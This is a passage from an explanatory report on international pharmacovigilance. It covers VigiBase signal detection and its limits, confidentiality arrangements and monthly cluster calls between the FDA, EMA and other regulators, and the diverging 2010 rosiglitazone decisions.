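| The original example | 25 | 10.0 | 1.28 | 0.66 |
| A news story prompts 25 more reports of fainting on the drug | 50 | 10.2 | 2.24 | 1.81 |
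| Ten of the original 25 turn out to be duplicates | 15 | 9.9 | 0.57 | −0.25 |
| A vaccination campaign adds 150,000 reports, 15,000 of them of fainting | 25 | 34.8 | −0.47 | −1.09 |

In the last case the drug's own reports have not changed. The vaccine reports have made fainting so common in the database that 25 cases are now fewer than expected, and a search that relied on the IC would miss them. This could easily happen, since reports on Covid-19 vaccines make up 13.9 per cent of VigiBase. Panajotovikj and Mestres excluded these reports from all their signal calculations.

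Duplicates arise when, for example, a doctor and a company both report the same patient. The Uppsala centre uses matching software to look for them. *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination*, a study based on data from December 2022, excluded the 667,322 reports that the centre suspected were duplicates, about 2 per cent of the total. Panajotovikj and Mestres, using their own method, removed nearly 7 per cent at the end of 2025, reducing 42.4 million reports to 39.5 million. Their method may discard some genuine cases because it treats a field that is blank in both reports as a match, and the true number of duplicates is unknown.

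Agreement between two databases is not independent confirmation when they share many of the same reports. Zhong and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation (0.998) between the reactions reported for resmetirom in the FDA's database and in VigiBase, but they caution that this is not independent validation. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that more than half of the FDA's reports are also in VigiBase, so the two sets of resmetirom reports probably describe many of the same patients.

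### From an alert to a published signal

People have to decide which statistical alerts deserve attention. The system Lindquist describes scores each report on how well it documents the case, based on items such as the patient's age, the dates of treatment and reaction, the dose and the outcome. The score helps reviewers find the cases they are likely to learn from.

They then assess whether the drug could have caused the reaction. They check whether the patient took the drug before the reaction began, whether the interval was plausible, and whether the reaction stopped when the treatment did. They also consider whether another illness or medicine could explain the reaction, and whether it fits with what pharmacologists know of how the drug works. The reports often lack this information. Of the 1,409 FDA reports on resmetirom, only 170 gave complete dates for both the treatment and the reaction,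 and 96 per cent did not record the patient's sex.

Richer countries send more reports, but their reports tend to be less complete. Dhakal sorted countries by a development index adjusted for inequality. In the most developed group, 82 per cent of reports fell below the centre's threshold for good documentation, compared with 44 per cent in the least developed group. Consumers sent nearly half of the reports in the most developed group but only 14 per cent in the least developed, where physicians and pharmacists sent most of them. This is one likely reason for the difference, because a patient who can describe a reaction vividly may still not know the dose or the test results.

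If the link looks credible, the centre sends its assessment to the national centres and regulators through VigiLyze, the online system that members use to search and analyse VigiBase. According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Communicating signals*, the drug's company also receives the signal if it is the only company responsible for the drug. Where many companies make the same generic medicine, the national authorities may inform them. The centre later publishes signals in the WHO Pharmaceuticals Newsletter, which anyone can read, or in a scientific journal.

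Regulators therefore hear of a signal first, which gives them time to check their own data before patients read about a suspicion that may prove false and perhaps stop taking a medicine they need. But doctors continue to prescribe the drug in the meantime without knowing of the concern. Later publication limits this delay and makes it harder for a regulator to keep ignoring a signal, as the Canadian and Japanese authorities did for months with the private warnings about thalidomide.

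### A signal about statins

Regulators fairly quickly resolved one signal about statins, the widely used cholesterol drugs. In 2007 Ralph Edwards and two colleagues at the Uppsala centre published an analysis of about 40 reports in VigiBase of patients who had developed a condition resembling amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) while taking a statin. ALS destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles and is usually fatal within a few years. The FDA had also noticed more ALS reports in its own database than it expected.

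More reports could not have settled the question, since statins are so common that many people who develop ALS will already be taking one. The FDA therefore examined 41 long-term clinical trials that compared statins with a placebo. In September 2008, a little over a year after the Uppsala paper, it announced that nine of about 64,000 patients on statins had developed ALS, compared with ten of about 56,000 on placebo. The FDA advised doctors not to change how they prescribed the drugs.

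The suspicion was reasonable but probably mistaken. The trials included only 19 cases, so their results were compatible with anything from a two-thirds reduction in risk to almost a doubling. They made a large effect unlikely but didn't rule out a small one. The FDA could answer the question this well only because companies had already run very large statin trials for other reasons. For most medicines, a regulator would have to start a new study or search hospital records.

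The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Signal library* collects the signals published in the newsletter since 2012, with a caution that later information might change their conclusions. Nobody seems to keep a count of how many led to a warning, a restriction or a withdrawal, or of how long that took. Compiling one would be difficult, because each country decides separately and a regulator that changes a label may already have suspected the same problem from its own reports.

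### What the reports leave out

Most adverse drug reactions never reach a national centre. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting and found that a median of 94 per cent of reactions went unreported.

If doctors report only one case in ten, whatever the drug or reaction, the observed and expected counts used to calculate the IC both shrink to a tenth and their ratio stays the same. The main loss is precision, because smaller counts give a wider margin of error. Uneven reporting is a bigger problem. Doctors tend to report reactions to new drugs more readily than reactions to old ones, and a harm that nobody connects with a medicine, like the first birth defects from thalidomide, may produce no reports at all.

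Attempts to make doctors report more have often had disappointing results. In *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, an episode of the podcast Drug Safety Matters, the Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann argues that lack of time is not the main obstacle. He says doctors care most about the patient in front of them, and a report to a distant agency does nothing for that patient. He wants them to record reactions properly in the patient's electronic notes, which would help with the next prescription.

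Reporting also varies between countries. Excluding reports about Covid-19 vaccination, 44 per cent of VigiBase reports with a known origin come from the Americas, 27 per cent from Europe and 1.6 per cent from Africa. Dhakal found that differences in human development account for a little under half of the variation in countries' reporting rates. A harm that mainly affects people in poorer countries, perhaps because it involves a local disease or a medicine that rich countries no longer use, will be harder to find.

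The reports also don't show how many people took the drug, and better reporting would not fix that. The 25 people who fainted might be among 10,000 users or 10 million. If every case had been reported, the risk would be 1 in 400 in the first group and 1 in 400,000 in the second. A regulator might withdraw the drug at the higher risk and do nothing at the lower one, but the IC would be 1.28 either way. To tell the two situations apart, the regulator needs sales figures, prescription records or a proper study.

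An accurate signal protects patients only once a national regulator acts on it, and the centre cannot order a regulator to act. According to the WHO, the World Health Assembly urged countries in May 2026 to strengthen their monitoring systems, but the resolution gives the centre no power over them. *Designing human-centred pharmacovigilance for real-world patient protection* (2026), an article in the centre's magazine, Uppsala Reports, describes a "performance gap" between what safety specialists know and how well patients are protected. It notes that preventable harm can continue even after a regulator has acted, if the warning is hard to understand or nobody is clearly responsible for following it.

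### American reports after the US left the WHO

In November 2023 the programme had 178 members, of which 156 were full members and 22 were associates still preparing to meet the reporting requirements, according to the St Vincent and the Grenadines Ministry of Health. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre now puts the total at more than 180 countries and regions. *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database, counted more than 40 million reports at the end of 2024, about a fifth of them on vaccines. A year later the database held 42.4 million, including duplicates.

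The United States has long been the largest contributor to the database. Lindquist's figures show about 954,000 American reports between 2000 and 2005, compared with 116,000 from Britain, in second place. The US withdrawal from the WHO was therefore a serious matter for the database. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced the departure on 22 January. The government said it would deal with the WHO only to carry out the withdrawal, according to The Pharma Letter's *USA completes WHO withdrawal, dues dispute simmers* (2026). Taken literally, that would stop the FDA from sending reports to a WHO programme. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reported a statement by the Infectious Diseases Society of America that the country would no longer take part in the WHO's influenza surveillance.

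Neither the FDA nor the Uppsala centre appears to have said publicly whether the centre still receives American drug reports. Figures from VigiAccess, the public website that shows totals from VigiBase, suggest that it does. Alorfi and Algarni found 994 lecanemab reports dated between 1 January and 13 September 2026. Asia, Europe and Oceania together had supplied 635 since the first report in 2021. Even if all 635 had arrived in 2026, at least 359 of that year's reports must have come from the Americas.

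The true number is probably much higher. The Americas have sent 80 per cent of all lecanemab reports, and the same share of the 994 would be about 800. Some will be Canadian or Latin American, but the United States approved the drug well before its neighbours did. Worldwide reports also rose from about three a day in 2025 to nearly four in 2026, even though losing the main contributor should have cut the rate sharply. A large batch sent in the first three weeks of January, before the withdrawal took effect, could explain some of these reports, but hardly most of them.

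The report counts for resmetirom are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. VigiBase had 1,417 reports on the drug by 30 May 2026, slightly more than the 1,409 that Zhong and colleagues found in the FDA's data up to the end of March. If American reports had stopped in January, VigiBase would probably have had fewer than the FDA. The two totals are not strictly comparable, though, because the researchers filtered only the FDA's reports.

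A future interruption might have a technical cause rather than a political one. *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the FDA began merging its separate reporting systems into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, on 11 March 2026. Changes on that scale can disrupt data transfers.

If the FDA stopped sending reports, the European transfer could not make up for them, because it covers only reactions that occurred in the EU. The Uppsala centre could download the files the FDA publishes every quarter, but these leave out the doctors' written accounts, which reviewers rely on to judge whether a drug caused a reaction. A direct agreement between the FDA and the centre would work better. The centre is legally separate from the WHO, and the EMA already sends it data on terms the two settled in an exchange of letters.

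## Confidentiality arrangements and regular talks between agencies

The Uppsala database cannot show how many people have taken a drug. The company that sells the drug knows roughly how much it has supplied, and regulators can often get those figures. Regulators also have unpublished trial results, factory inspection reports and draft assessments by their own scientists, any of which may answer a question that adverse reaction reports raise but cannot answer. Most of this material is confidential, so a regulator needs legal permission to share it with a colleague abroad.

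### Why confidentiality gets in the way

Some of the confidential material that regulators hold comes from companies, which hand over sales figures and details of their manufacturing processes expecting the regulator to keep them private, because competitors could use them. The rest is the regulator's own unfinished work. A reviewer may suspect in March that a drug damages the liver and decide by May that it does not. If the March draft leaked, some patients would stop taking a medicine they needed, and investors might sell the company's shares over a mistake.

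American rules also make sharing harder. Once the FDA gives a record to one member of the public, it generally has to make the record available to everyone. Foreign officials count as members of the public unless an exception applies, so sending a confidential file to the EMA without one would generally mean making the file public.

In 1993, the FDA made an exception for non-public data on safety, effectiveness and quality. When it proposed widening the exception, it noted that regulators of aircraft, pesticides and nuclear power were also talking more to their foreign counterparts. Its *Public Information; Communications With State and Foreign Government Officials* (1995) then extended the exception to draft rules and other internal documents.

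The present conditions are in section 20.89 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015). FindLaw's copy, dated January 2025, has the same wording. Section 708(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets additional rules for trade secrets.

| Information | What the foreign authority must provide | What the FDA must decide |
|---|---|---|
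| Confidential commercial information, such as sales figures | A written statement of its legal power to keep the information private, and a written promise to do so | That sharing would serve public health, or that the company has agreed in writing |
| Draft rules and other internal documents | Legal power to protect them, and no disclosure until the FDA confirms in writing that they are no longer confidential | That the exchange is reasonably necessary for cooperation between regulators |
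| Trade secrets about manufacturing, without the company's permission | A written agreement to protect them | That the foreign government is able to keep trade secrets, and that the case is one of the few the law allows |

The rule on commercial information matters most for drug safety. The company's consent is only one way to satisfy it, so a company cannot stop the FDA from warning foreign regulators about its product. An unfinished FDA assessment often quotes company data. When it does, the FDA must either remove the data, as it explained when it revised the rule in 2000, or also meet the conditions for commercial information.

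For a long time, the FDA needed a company's express written permission to share trade secrets about how it makes a drug with foreign governments. The one narrow exception was for foreign scientists working on a joint review at the FDA's own premises. Congress relaxed this rule in 2012 by adding section 708(c) (21 U.S.C. 379(c)). An official no lower than the FDA's commissioner must first certify that the foreign government can protect trade secrets. The FDA can then share trade secrets from a factory inspection if the other government could have obtained them anyway. It can also share trade secrets as part of an investigation, or to alert the other government that it may need to investigate, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that a drug will probably cause death or serious harm.

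Suppose several patients go into shock after being injected with a drug made at one factory, and inspectors suspect a solvent used in the company's secret purification step. The FDA could tell a certified government about the solvent without asking the company. It could not do so if a few patients had only mild headaches, or if the other government was just curious about the process.

The 2012 law also protects information coming into the United States. Foreign regulators had reason to worry that a journalist or a rival company might obtain their documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDA can now refuse such a request if the documents concern, for example, a drug with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm. It can do so only if the foreign government supplied the documents voluntarily on condition of secrecy, under a written agreement. The law does not let the FDA withhold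 them from Congress or disobey a court order.

FDA's *Disclosure of Non-Public Information to Foreign Government Officials* (2020) lists the officials who may authorise sharing, so individual reviewers do not make these decisions alone. The officials may approve a series of disclosures at once, which is necessary in practice for staff who talk to foreign colleagues every month.

### What the recipient promises

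The FDA calls the written promise a confidentiality commitment. Usually each authority signs one for the other, and the two commitments form a confidentiality arrangement.

In its September 2010 commitment, published as FDA's *EMA Europe*, the EMA certifies that it has the legal authority to keep the FDA's information from the public. It promises not to publish the information unless the FDA agrees or confirms that it is no longer confidential, or, for personal details, unless the person concerned gives written permission. If a court or legislature seeks the information, the EMA will tell the FDA promptly and take legal steps to keep it from becoming public. It will also tell the FDA about any change in law or policy that affects its ability to keep these promises.

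The EMA cannot promise complete secrecy, because EU law gives the public a right of access to documents held by EU bodies. Exceptions protect commercial interests and unfinished decisions, among other things, but the EU's courts decide how broadly they apply. In their 2017 commitment to the FDA, the EMA and the European Commission's health directorate acknowledged this limit and promised only to rely in good faith on any exception that applies.

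The courts sometimes allow disclosure over a company's objections. A&O Shearman's *EMA transparency policy upheld by General Court* describes a case in which the drug company Pari Pharma tried to stop the EMA from releasing reports that contained both public and non-public data. The court was willing to consider protecting particular passages, but the company could not show that any of them was confidential. That case concerned a company's secrets rather than a foreign regulator's, and the exceptions for international relations might protect the FDA's documents more.

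The 2017 commitment also allows the EMA to pass FDA information to a national agency that has an equivalent arrangement with the FDA. Experts from national agencies do much of the EMA's scientific work, so the information would be of limited use if it stayed within the EMA. Until a national agency had such an arrangement, the EMA could continue sending it everything except trade secrets, under the EMA's own cooperation agreement with the national agencies.

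Newer commitments contain much more on computer security. On 23 July 2026 the FDA signed one covering information from Japan's health ministry and the PMDA. In this *Statement of Authority and Confidentiality Commitment*, the FDA makes nine undertakings, including to follow the US government's cybersecurity standards, to give access only to staff who need the information for their work, and to destroy it when they no longer need it. The FDA must report any suspected leak, even an accidental one, within one day of discovering it.

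### How the arrangements became permanent

On 12 September 2003, the EU and the United States exchanged letters agreeing to share confidential information for a two-year trial period and then assess the results. They found the arrangement useful and extended it for five years, as FDA's *Extension of Confidentiality Arrangement* (2005) records. EMA's *European Medicines Agency and U.S. Food and Drug Administration extend confidentiality arrangements* (2010) announced an extension with no end date. The Commission's health directorate kept a separate arrangement with the FDA.

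In August 2017 the agencies exchanged new commitments that let the FDA send complete factory inspection reports, including trade secrets. Congress had made this possible five years earlier. According to the EMA's *Confidentiality arrangements*, the agencies now share information throughout a medicine's life, including early scientific advice, suspected reactions, safety concerns in companies' periodic reports, and studies that companies must carry out after approval.

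The EU's arrangement with Japan dates from 2 February 2007 and was also temporary at first. The original term ended exactly five years later, and on that day EU officials wrote to Tokyo about an extension (EMA, 2012). A renewal in 2013 extended the arrangement to February 2018 and allowed further five-year extensions, according to The Pharma Letter's *EMA and European Commission renew confidentiality arrangement with Japan*. The EMA's *Japan* still gives 2013 as the date of the last renewal, which would mean that the arrangement lapsed eight years ago. Later renewals are probably just missing from it, because the PMDA belongs to the Pharmacovigilance Cluster, whose members exchange information under such arrangements.

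Canada also signed a confidentiality arrangement with the EU in 2007. The two sides renewed it in 2013 and again in 2020, when they made it permanent and added references to personal data law, according to the EMA's *Canada*. Under the EMA's *Implementation Plan* (2009), staff held regular talks on cancer drugs and veterinary medicines, and could add other subjects without formally changing the plan.

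### Permission without a duty

A confidentiality arrangement removes a legal obstacle to sharing but does not require either side to share. The FDA says this about its own commitments. The 2017 text leaves the sharing of trade secrets to the FDA's discretion, and the EMA's *Implementation Plan* for the US arrangement refers only to a "possible exchange" of information. The FDA could learn of a dangerous drug reaction and tell nobody abroad without breaking its arrangement with the EMA.

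The duties apply only after an agency has shared information, and they are not treaty obligations. Both the 2017 and 2026 commitments state that the signatories do not intend to create rights or obligations under international law. If one government broke its commitment, another could not use the text to sue, but it could stop sharing information. The commitments also state that a leak could seriously jeopardise future cooperation. That risk deters agencies that expect to need each other's information for decades, but it would restrain a government less if it no longer cared about cooperating.

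A confidentiality arrangement also differs from a mutual recognition agreement, under which one authority accepts work done by another. The EU has such agreements with the United States, Canada and Japan on factory inspections. For some types of medicine, a European regulator can rely on an American inspection of an American factory and need not retest each batch when it arrives. The agreements do not require either side to accept the other's judgement about whether a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. The EU and Japan concluded their agreement in 2001, according to the EMA, six years before they had an arrangement for exchanging confidential information about medicines more generally.

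The FDA also uses cooperative arrangements, which express a willingness to work together but do not permit it to share confidential information. Two agencies can therefore announce a partnership and still be unable to discuss an unpublished safety assessment. The EU's AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality arrangements.

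### Compulsory alerts inside the EU

Under the EU's main directive on human medicines, 2001/83/EC, a national authority that is considering suspending or revoking a drug's authorisation because of a safety concern must tell the other member states, the EMA and the Commission. If the drug is on sale in more than one member state, the notification can start an urgent European review, in which PRAC has 60 days to make a recommendation.

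An authority that uses its emergency power to immediately suspend a drug must give the others its reasons by the end of the next working day. Authorities must give each other at least 24 hours' notice before announcing a safety concern, unless the public needs to know sooner.

National authorities have traditionally called their urgent messages rapid alerts and used a separate category, non-urgent information, for questions such as whether colleagues had received similar reports. Faulty batches have their own alert system because a contaminated batch may need a recall within hours even when nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

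These duties are practical partly because the EU has shared medicines law and common institutions that can decide how to respond. If a French authority reports a concern, PRAC will examine it, and the review can lead to a decision for the whole Union. No equivalent body has authority over both the EMA and the FDA. The two sides could still adopt a duty to notify each other, but they have chosen to rely on regular contact instead.

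### The Pharmacovigilance Cluster

The FDA and the EMA have posted liaison officials to each other's offices since 2009, and the PMDA has had a representative at the EMA since late that year. Regulators also meet in "clusters", groups of specialists who regularly discuss one subject. The FDA and the EMA say the drug-safety cluster dates from 2013, although they announced it only in February 2014.

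At first, the cluster was essentially a conversation between the EMA and the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials' *EMA and FDA Extend Cooperation on Pharmacovigilance* (2014) reported monthly teleconferences, which Canadian and Japanese regulators joined as observers. Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA and FDA to start monthly transatlantic drug safety teleconferences* (2014) reported that five or six EMA staff would attend, with a similar number from the FDA and some members of PRAC. The EMA's spokeswoman said the calls would help each agency understand the other's thinking, but each would still follow its own law.

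Health Canada and Japan's PMDA are now core members alongside the EMA and the FDA, under the current terms of reference, dated 28 January 2026 and published as EMA's *Pharmacovigilance Cluster* (2026). Any of the four can propose topics. The EMA and the FDA chair the calls together and must both agree before another regulator can observe.

The FDA also lists the Australian and Swiss regulators as participants, perhaps because they attend as observers. Britain's regulator is on neither agency's list for this cluster, although it belongs to several other clusters. British experts sat on PRAC until Britain left the EU, so the country has lost a regular place in these discussions.

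Suppose PRAC is considering a new warning for the fainting drug from the earlier example. About a week before the next call, the EMA proposes the drug as a topic and circulates a draft agenda. The other three members agree, since the group chooses topics that matter to all four. The call takes place on a Wednesday between two of PRAC's monthly meetings, so the EMA can report what happened at the last meeting and what it expects at the next one.

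During the call, the PRAC member leading the assessment describes the cases and says the committee will probably recommend a warning. One of the cluster's main purposes is for members to tell each other about expected action and the accompanying announcements before anyone decides or publishes anything. FDA staff might reply that they have seen few such cases, or that they have hospital data the EMA lacks. The EMA can send its draft assessment, but nobody writes new reports for the call.

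The members then agree on short action points and enter them in a shared tracking table. For example, the FDA might agree to search its hospital data before PRAC meets. None of the four may reveal what another agency told them without that agency's permission. When PRAC makes its recommendation, the other three can have answers ready for worried patients and doctors, and they might publish their own advice the same day.

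A call like this in November 1961 would have let Canadian and Japanese officials question their German colleagues about Lenz's evidence on thalidomide.

There are about eleven calls a year, because PRAC does not meet in August. Each lasts up to two hours and normally covers no more than six topics, which allows for some 66 topics a year and leaves 20 minutes for each on a full agenda. That is enough time to warn colleagues and explain a line of reasoning, but too little for four agencies to examine a large body of evidence together. Members can arrange a separate call for that, deal with a question in writing, or invite each other to observe a PRAC discussion. They can also add an urgent topic shortly before a call.

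Confidentiality becomes more complicated as the group grows, because the members rely on bilateral arrangements rather than one joint agreement. Each member must promise confidentiality to every other member, so four members need 12 commitments and n members need n(n − 1). Adding Australia and Switzerland would raise the total to 30. A single missing arrangement could prevent one member from speaking freely while another was on the call.

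The terms call for decisions by consensus "to the greatest extent possible". This rule presumably applies to the cluster's internal business, such as its agenda and action points, because its stated goal is to support each region's assessment of risk. The agencies never intended the cluster to produce identical decisions about drugs. Several other clusters, including those on vaccines and generic medicines, aim to bring requirements closer together.

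### What the clusters have achieved

Teixeira, Kweder and Saint-Raymond, in *Clinical Pharmacology & Therapeutics*, surveyed participants in the clusters and counted about 30, with varying membership, covering every phase of a medicine's life. They describe contact between regulators as almost daily. The number of clusters has since stayed much the same. A later anniversary document, the EMA's *EU/US collaboration on medicines regulation*, gives 31, and the EMA's *Cluster activities*, revised in July 2026, describes 29. Seven of those 29 meet every month, including the one on drug safety.

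The study shows that regulators talk to each other a great deal. Two of its authors worked for the EMA and the FDA, which probably helped them reach participants but also means that insiders were describing their own system. A count of groups cannot show whether warnings reached patients sooner. For that, researchers would need to know when each agency first suspected a harm, when it told the others and when it acted. The first two dates are usually confidential.

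The EMA and the FDA jointly analysed 107 applications for new medicines on which both agencies made decisions between 2014 and 2016. The EMA reports that they agreed on more than 90 per cent of the applications, so they differed on no more than ten. They differed most often because they reached different conclusions about how well the drug worked, and next most often because they had received different clinical data.

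The EMA attributes the high rate of agreement to greater investment in dialogue and cooperation since 2003. That may be partly right, but the agencies also judge much the same trials by similar scientific standards, so they could have agreed on most applications without talking. The analysis covers only 2014–2016, so it cannot show whether agreement increased after 2003. It also concerns approvals, and regulators may find it harder to agree about a suspected harm because the evidence is often weaker.

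### Does closed exchange hide disagreement?

Critics can fairly object that this system keeps disagreements from the people they affect. If the FDA's scientists tell PRAC that a proposed warning is unnecessary, European patients will probably never hear about that advice. American patients may not learn that European experts considered their medicine more dangerous than its label suggests. The cluster's agendas and action points are internal, and its annual report goes only to participants. An agency that ignored a foreign warning could escape criticism for years because nobody outside knew about it, much as Japan's health ministry did for five months over thalidomide.

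The agencies' main defense of confidentiality is that early sharing depends on it, and they describe it as critical in the commitments themselves. This is convincing for the period before a decision. If remarks on a cluster call could appear in the press, an official with a weak but worrying suspicion would be wise to keep quiet until the evidence was stronger, and the other agencies would lose the advance notice they most need.

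They can also point out that much of the surrounding work is public. PRAC publishes its agendas, minutes and recommendations, and the FDA posts a list of potential safety signals every quarter. The joint analysis of approvals publicly explained why decisions had differed. At a 2018 conference recorded in DIA's *Proceedings*, officials from both agencies spoke to an audience about children's medicines, rare diseases and access to data, and acknowledged a point on which both wanted more alignment.

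These publications only partly answer the criticism. An outsider can see from the final decisions that two agencies disagreed, but not whether one had warned the other months earlier or how the other replied. The case for secrecy is much weaker once both agencies have made their decisions. Publishing a list of the previous year's topics, with a short explanation wherever the members acted differently, would reveal little that could frighten patients or help a competitor. The cluster's rules would allow this if each agency agreed to release its own information.

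American law already puts a time limit on some of this secrecy. In 2012, Congress created a special protection for drug information from foreign governments. It lasts until a date set in the written agreement, or for no more than 36 months if the agreement gives no date. After that, the FDA can withhold a document only if one of the ordinary exemptions applies.

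## When regulators decide differently on the same drug

Regulators who talk every month still sometimes act differently on the same drug and the same suspected harm. One authority may have made a mistake that leaves its patients worse off, or both may be right because their patients, diseases or laws differ. Asking what would have to change for the two to act alike helps to tell these cases apart.

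| Cause of the difference | What would bring the decisions together |
|---|---|
| Different information | Each authority sees the other's files |
| Different readings of the same evidence | New evidence strong enough to persuade both |
| Different local benefit and risk | The same level of disease and the same alternatives in both places |
| Different legal powers | The same range of actions open to both |
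| Politics | Leaders who follow their own scientists' assessment |

Sharing files helps only with differences in information, and would not by itself have ended Canada's three-month delay over thalidomide.

Regulators can also differ in how they treat uncertainty. *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19* (Lexchin, Graham and colleagues, 2020) describes two comparisons of how the FDA and the EMA judge cancer drugs. Both found that the agencies approach risk differently, but only one concluded that the FDA takes more risk. The FDA is sometimes the more cautious regulator. Of 37 medicines with new mechanisms that Europe or Canada approved first, the FDA had initially rejected 12 on safety grounds.

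Sometimes two regulators disagree and both are wrong. Furberg (2007), in *Decisions by regulatory agencies*, looked at anti-inflammatory painkillers, some of which raise the risk of heart attacks. The European regulator expressed almost no concern about the older drugs in this group, while the US regulator treated them all as about as risky as celecoxib, a newer one. Furberg argues that both agencies missed the trials' finding that the risk varied widely among the older drugs and was highest for diclofenac.

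Many disagreements between regulators have more than one cause. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease and the EMA's experts rejected it. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* explains that the FDA used accelerated approval, a legal route that let it accept a reduction in brain plaques as a stand-in for a benefit to patients, provided the company later confirmed the benefit. The EU has a similar route, conditional authorisation, but the EMA did not believe that clearing plaques had been shown to help patients. The agencies read the evidence differently, and American law made it easier for the FDA to act on its reading.

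### Rosiglitazone before the split

The best-documented disagreement between the two agencies was over rosiglitazone, a pill for type 2 diabetes that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. It makes the body more sensitive to insulin, and by 2006 it was the best-selling diabetes pill in the world.

The FDA and the EMA differed about rosiglitazone from the beginning. The FDA approved it in 1999 as a first treatment, according to Pouwels and van Grootheest (2012), in *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA*. The EMA's scientific committee had similar data but refused that use, mainly because of doubts about its effects on the heart. In 2000 the EU allowed the drug only as an addition to other diabetes pills, and not for patients with heart failure. The company also agreed to run a long trial, later known as RECORD, on heart disease and death.

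The EMA was not always the stricter agency, however. In 2007 the FDA advised doctors not to combine rosiglitazone with insulin, because its own analysis had again linked the combination to heart problems. Later that year the EMA removed its ban on that combination. The two labels ended up similar because the FDA had tightened its advice while the EMA had relaxed its own.

In May 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, of the Cleveland Clinic, pooled the results of 42 trials of rosiglitazone. The review *Thiazolidinediones* reports that the odds of a heart attack were 43 per cent higher on the drug than in the comparison groups, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3 to 98 per cent higher. The odds of death from cardiovascular causes were 64 per cent higher, but that interval just included no increase. Most of the trials were short, and none had been designed to study the heart. They could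 do the analysis only because the company had been obliged to put its trial results on a public website, so the signal did not come from confidential exchange between regulators.

The analysis divided the FDA. Its drug-safety office wanted rosiglitazone off the market, arguing that the possible harm was serious enough to outweigh the uncertainty. The office that approves new drugs wanted stronger warnings and another trial. Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, chose the warnings. The two offices had the same files and worked under the same law, so their disagreement can't have come from differences in information or legal powers.

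RECORD, which was supposed to settle the matter, followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years and found almost no difference in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions, according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. It found a 14 per cent increase in heart attacks, with an interval from 20 per cent fewer to 63 per cent more. That interval includes the 43 per cent increase from the pooled trials, so RECORD neither confirmed nor refuted it. The trial was also open-label, so doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug, and this could have influenced which events the doctors reported to the committee that counted them.

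Two more studies appeared on 28 June 2010. One was an updated pooled analysis by Nissen and Wolski, and the other compared rosiglitazone in elderly Americans with pioglitazone, the only other drug of its type on sale. Both agencies reviewed the drug again. In July, 21 of the 33 outside experts on a panel advising the FDA thought the evidence raised a significant concern about heart disease relative to pioglitazone, but only seven thought so about deaths. The panel voted 20 to 12 to keep rosiglitazone on the market, and half of the 20 wanted tighter limits on its use.

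### 23 September 2010

The agencies announced their decisions at simultaneous briefings. The EMA recommended suspending the drug throughout the EU. Its *European Medicines Agency recommends suspension of Avandia, Avandamet and Avaglim* (2010) explains that use was already restricted and the committee had found no further way to reduce the risk. The suspension would last unless the company could identify a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the harms.

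The FDA kept the drug on sale with severe restrictions. Patients who were doing well on it could continue. New patients could have it only if other medicines did not control their blood sugar and, after talking to their doctor, they did not want pioglitazone. Under the rules described in the FDA's *Updated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2011), doctors and patients had to enrol in a special programme, and from November 2011 ordinary pharmacies could no longer supply the drug.

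*Avandia Stays, but Only for Some Diabetes Patients* (Salahi, 2010) reports Woodcock's account that the two agencies reached different decisions after reviewing the same data, and that each knew what the other was going to do. This advance notice let them coordinate their timing, and neither had to respond to a surprise from the other. Such notice is now routine in the Pharmacovigilance Cluster.

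Officials at both agencies cited the law to explain their different decisions. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, said the American decision reflected the agency's unique powers to restrict access. Hans-Georg Eichler, the EMA's senior medical officer, cited different legal frameworks, health systems and starting points (Perrone, 2010, *US restricts, EU bans controversial diabetes pill*). The legal explanation has some merit, because the FDA could make enrolment a condition of getting the drug, whereas the EMA had relied on warnings to doctors. A study of British records suggested that about 8 per cent of patients on rosiglitazone had a heart condition that should have ruled it out.

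But legal powers cannot be the whole explanation. Pouwels and van Grootheest point out that the FDA's decision implied some patients were better off with the drug, while the EMA had looked for such patients and found none. The agencies also drew opposite conclusions from the same doubt. Woodcock said the FDA was not withdrawing the drug because there was "considerable uncertainty about this signal", according to WBUR's *U.S. Restricts, E.U. Bans Controversial Diabetes Pill* (2010). In Europe, the company now had to show who benefited. The European approach seems better for a diabetic who could take pioglitazone instead, since that patient had little to lose from the suspension. It was harder on patients who felt they could not tolerate other diabetes drugs, whom Hamburg mentioned in remarks quoted in Scientific American's *Avandia restricted in U.S., banned in Europe*.

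The two decisions were closer in practice than the words "ban" and "restriction" suggest. Nissen expected the decisions to virtually end the drug's use worldwide. Before the enrolment programme began, the number of Americans filling prescriptions for the drug had fallen from 235,500 in January 2010 to about 119,000 in October.

### How the FDA changed its mind

The FDA did not trust how heart attacks and deaths were counted in RECORD, so it asked the company to pay for an independent review of the patients' records, as MDedge reported. The reviewers looked for missed events, contacted the original doctors again and made a new judgment on every case. They found little new, adding 328 person-years of follow-up for a total of 25,833.

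| Analysis | Outcome | Ratio, rosiglitazone to comparison | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 pooled trials, 2007 | Heart attack | 1.43 | 1.03–1.98 |
| RECORD, original count | Heart attack | 1.14 | 0.80–1.63 |
| RECORD, new count | Heart attack | 1.13 | 0.80–1.59 |
| RECORD, new count | Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 0.95 | 0.78–1.17 |
| RECORD, new count | Death from any cause | 0.86 | 0.68–1.08 |

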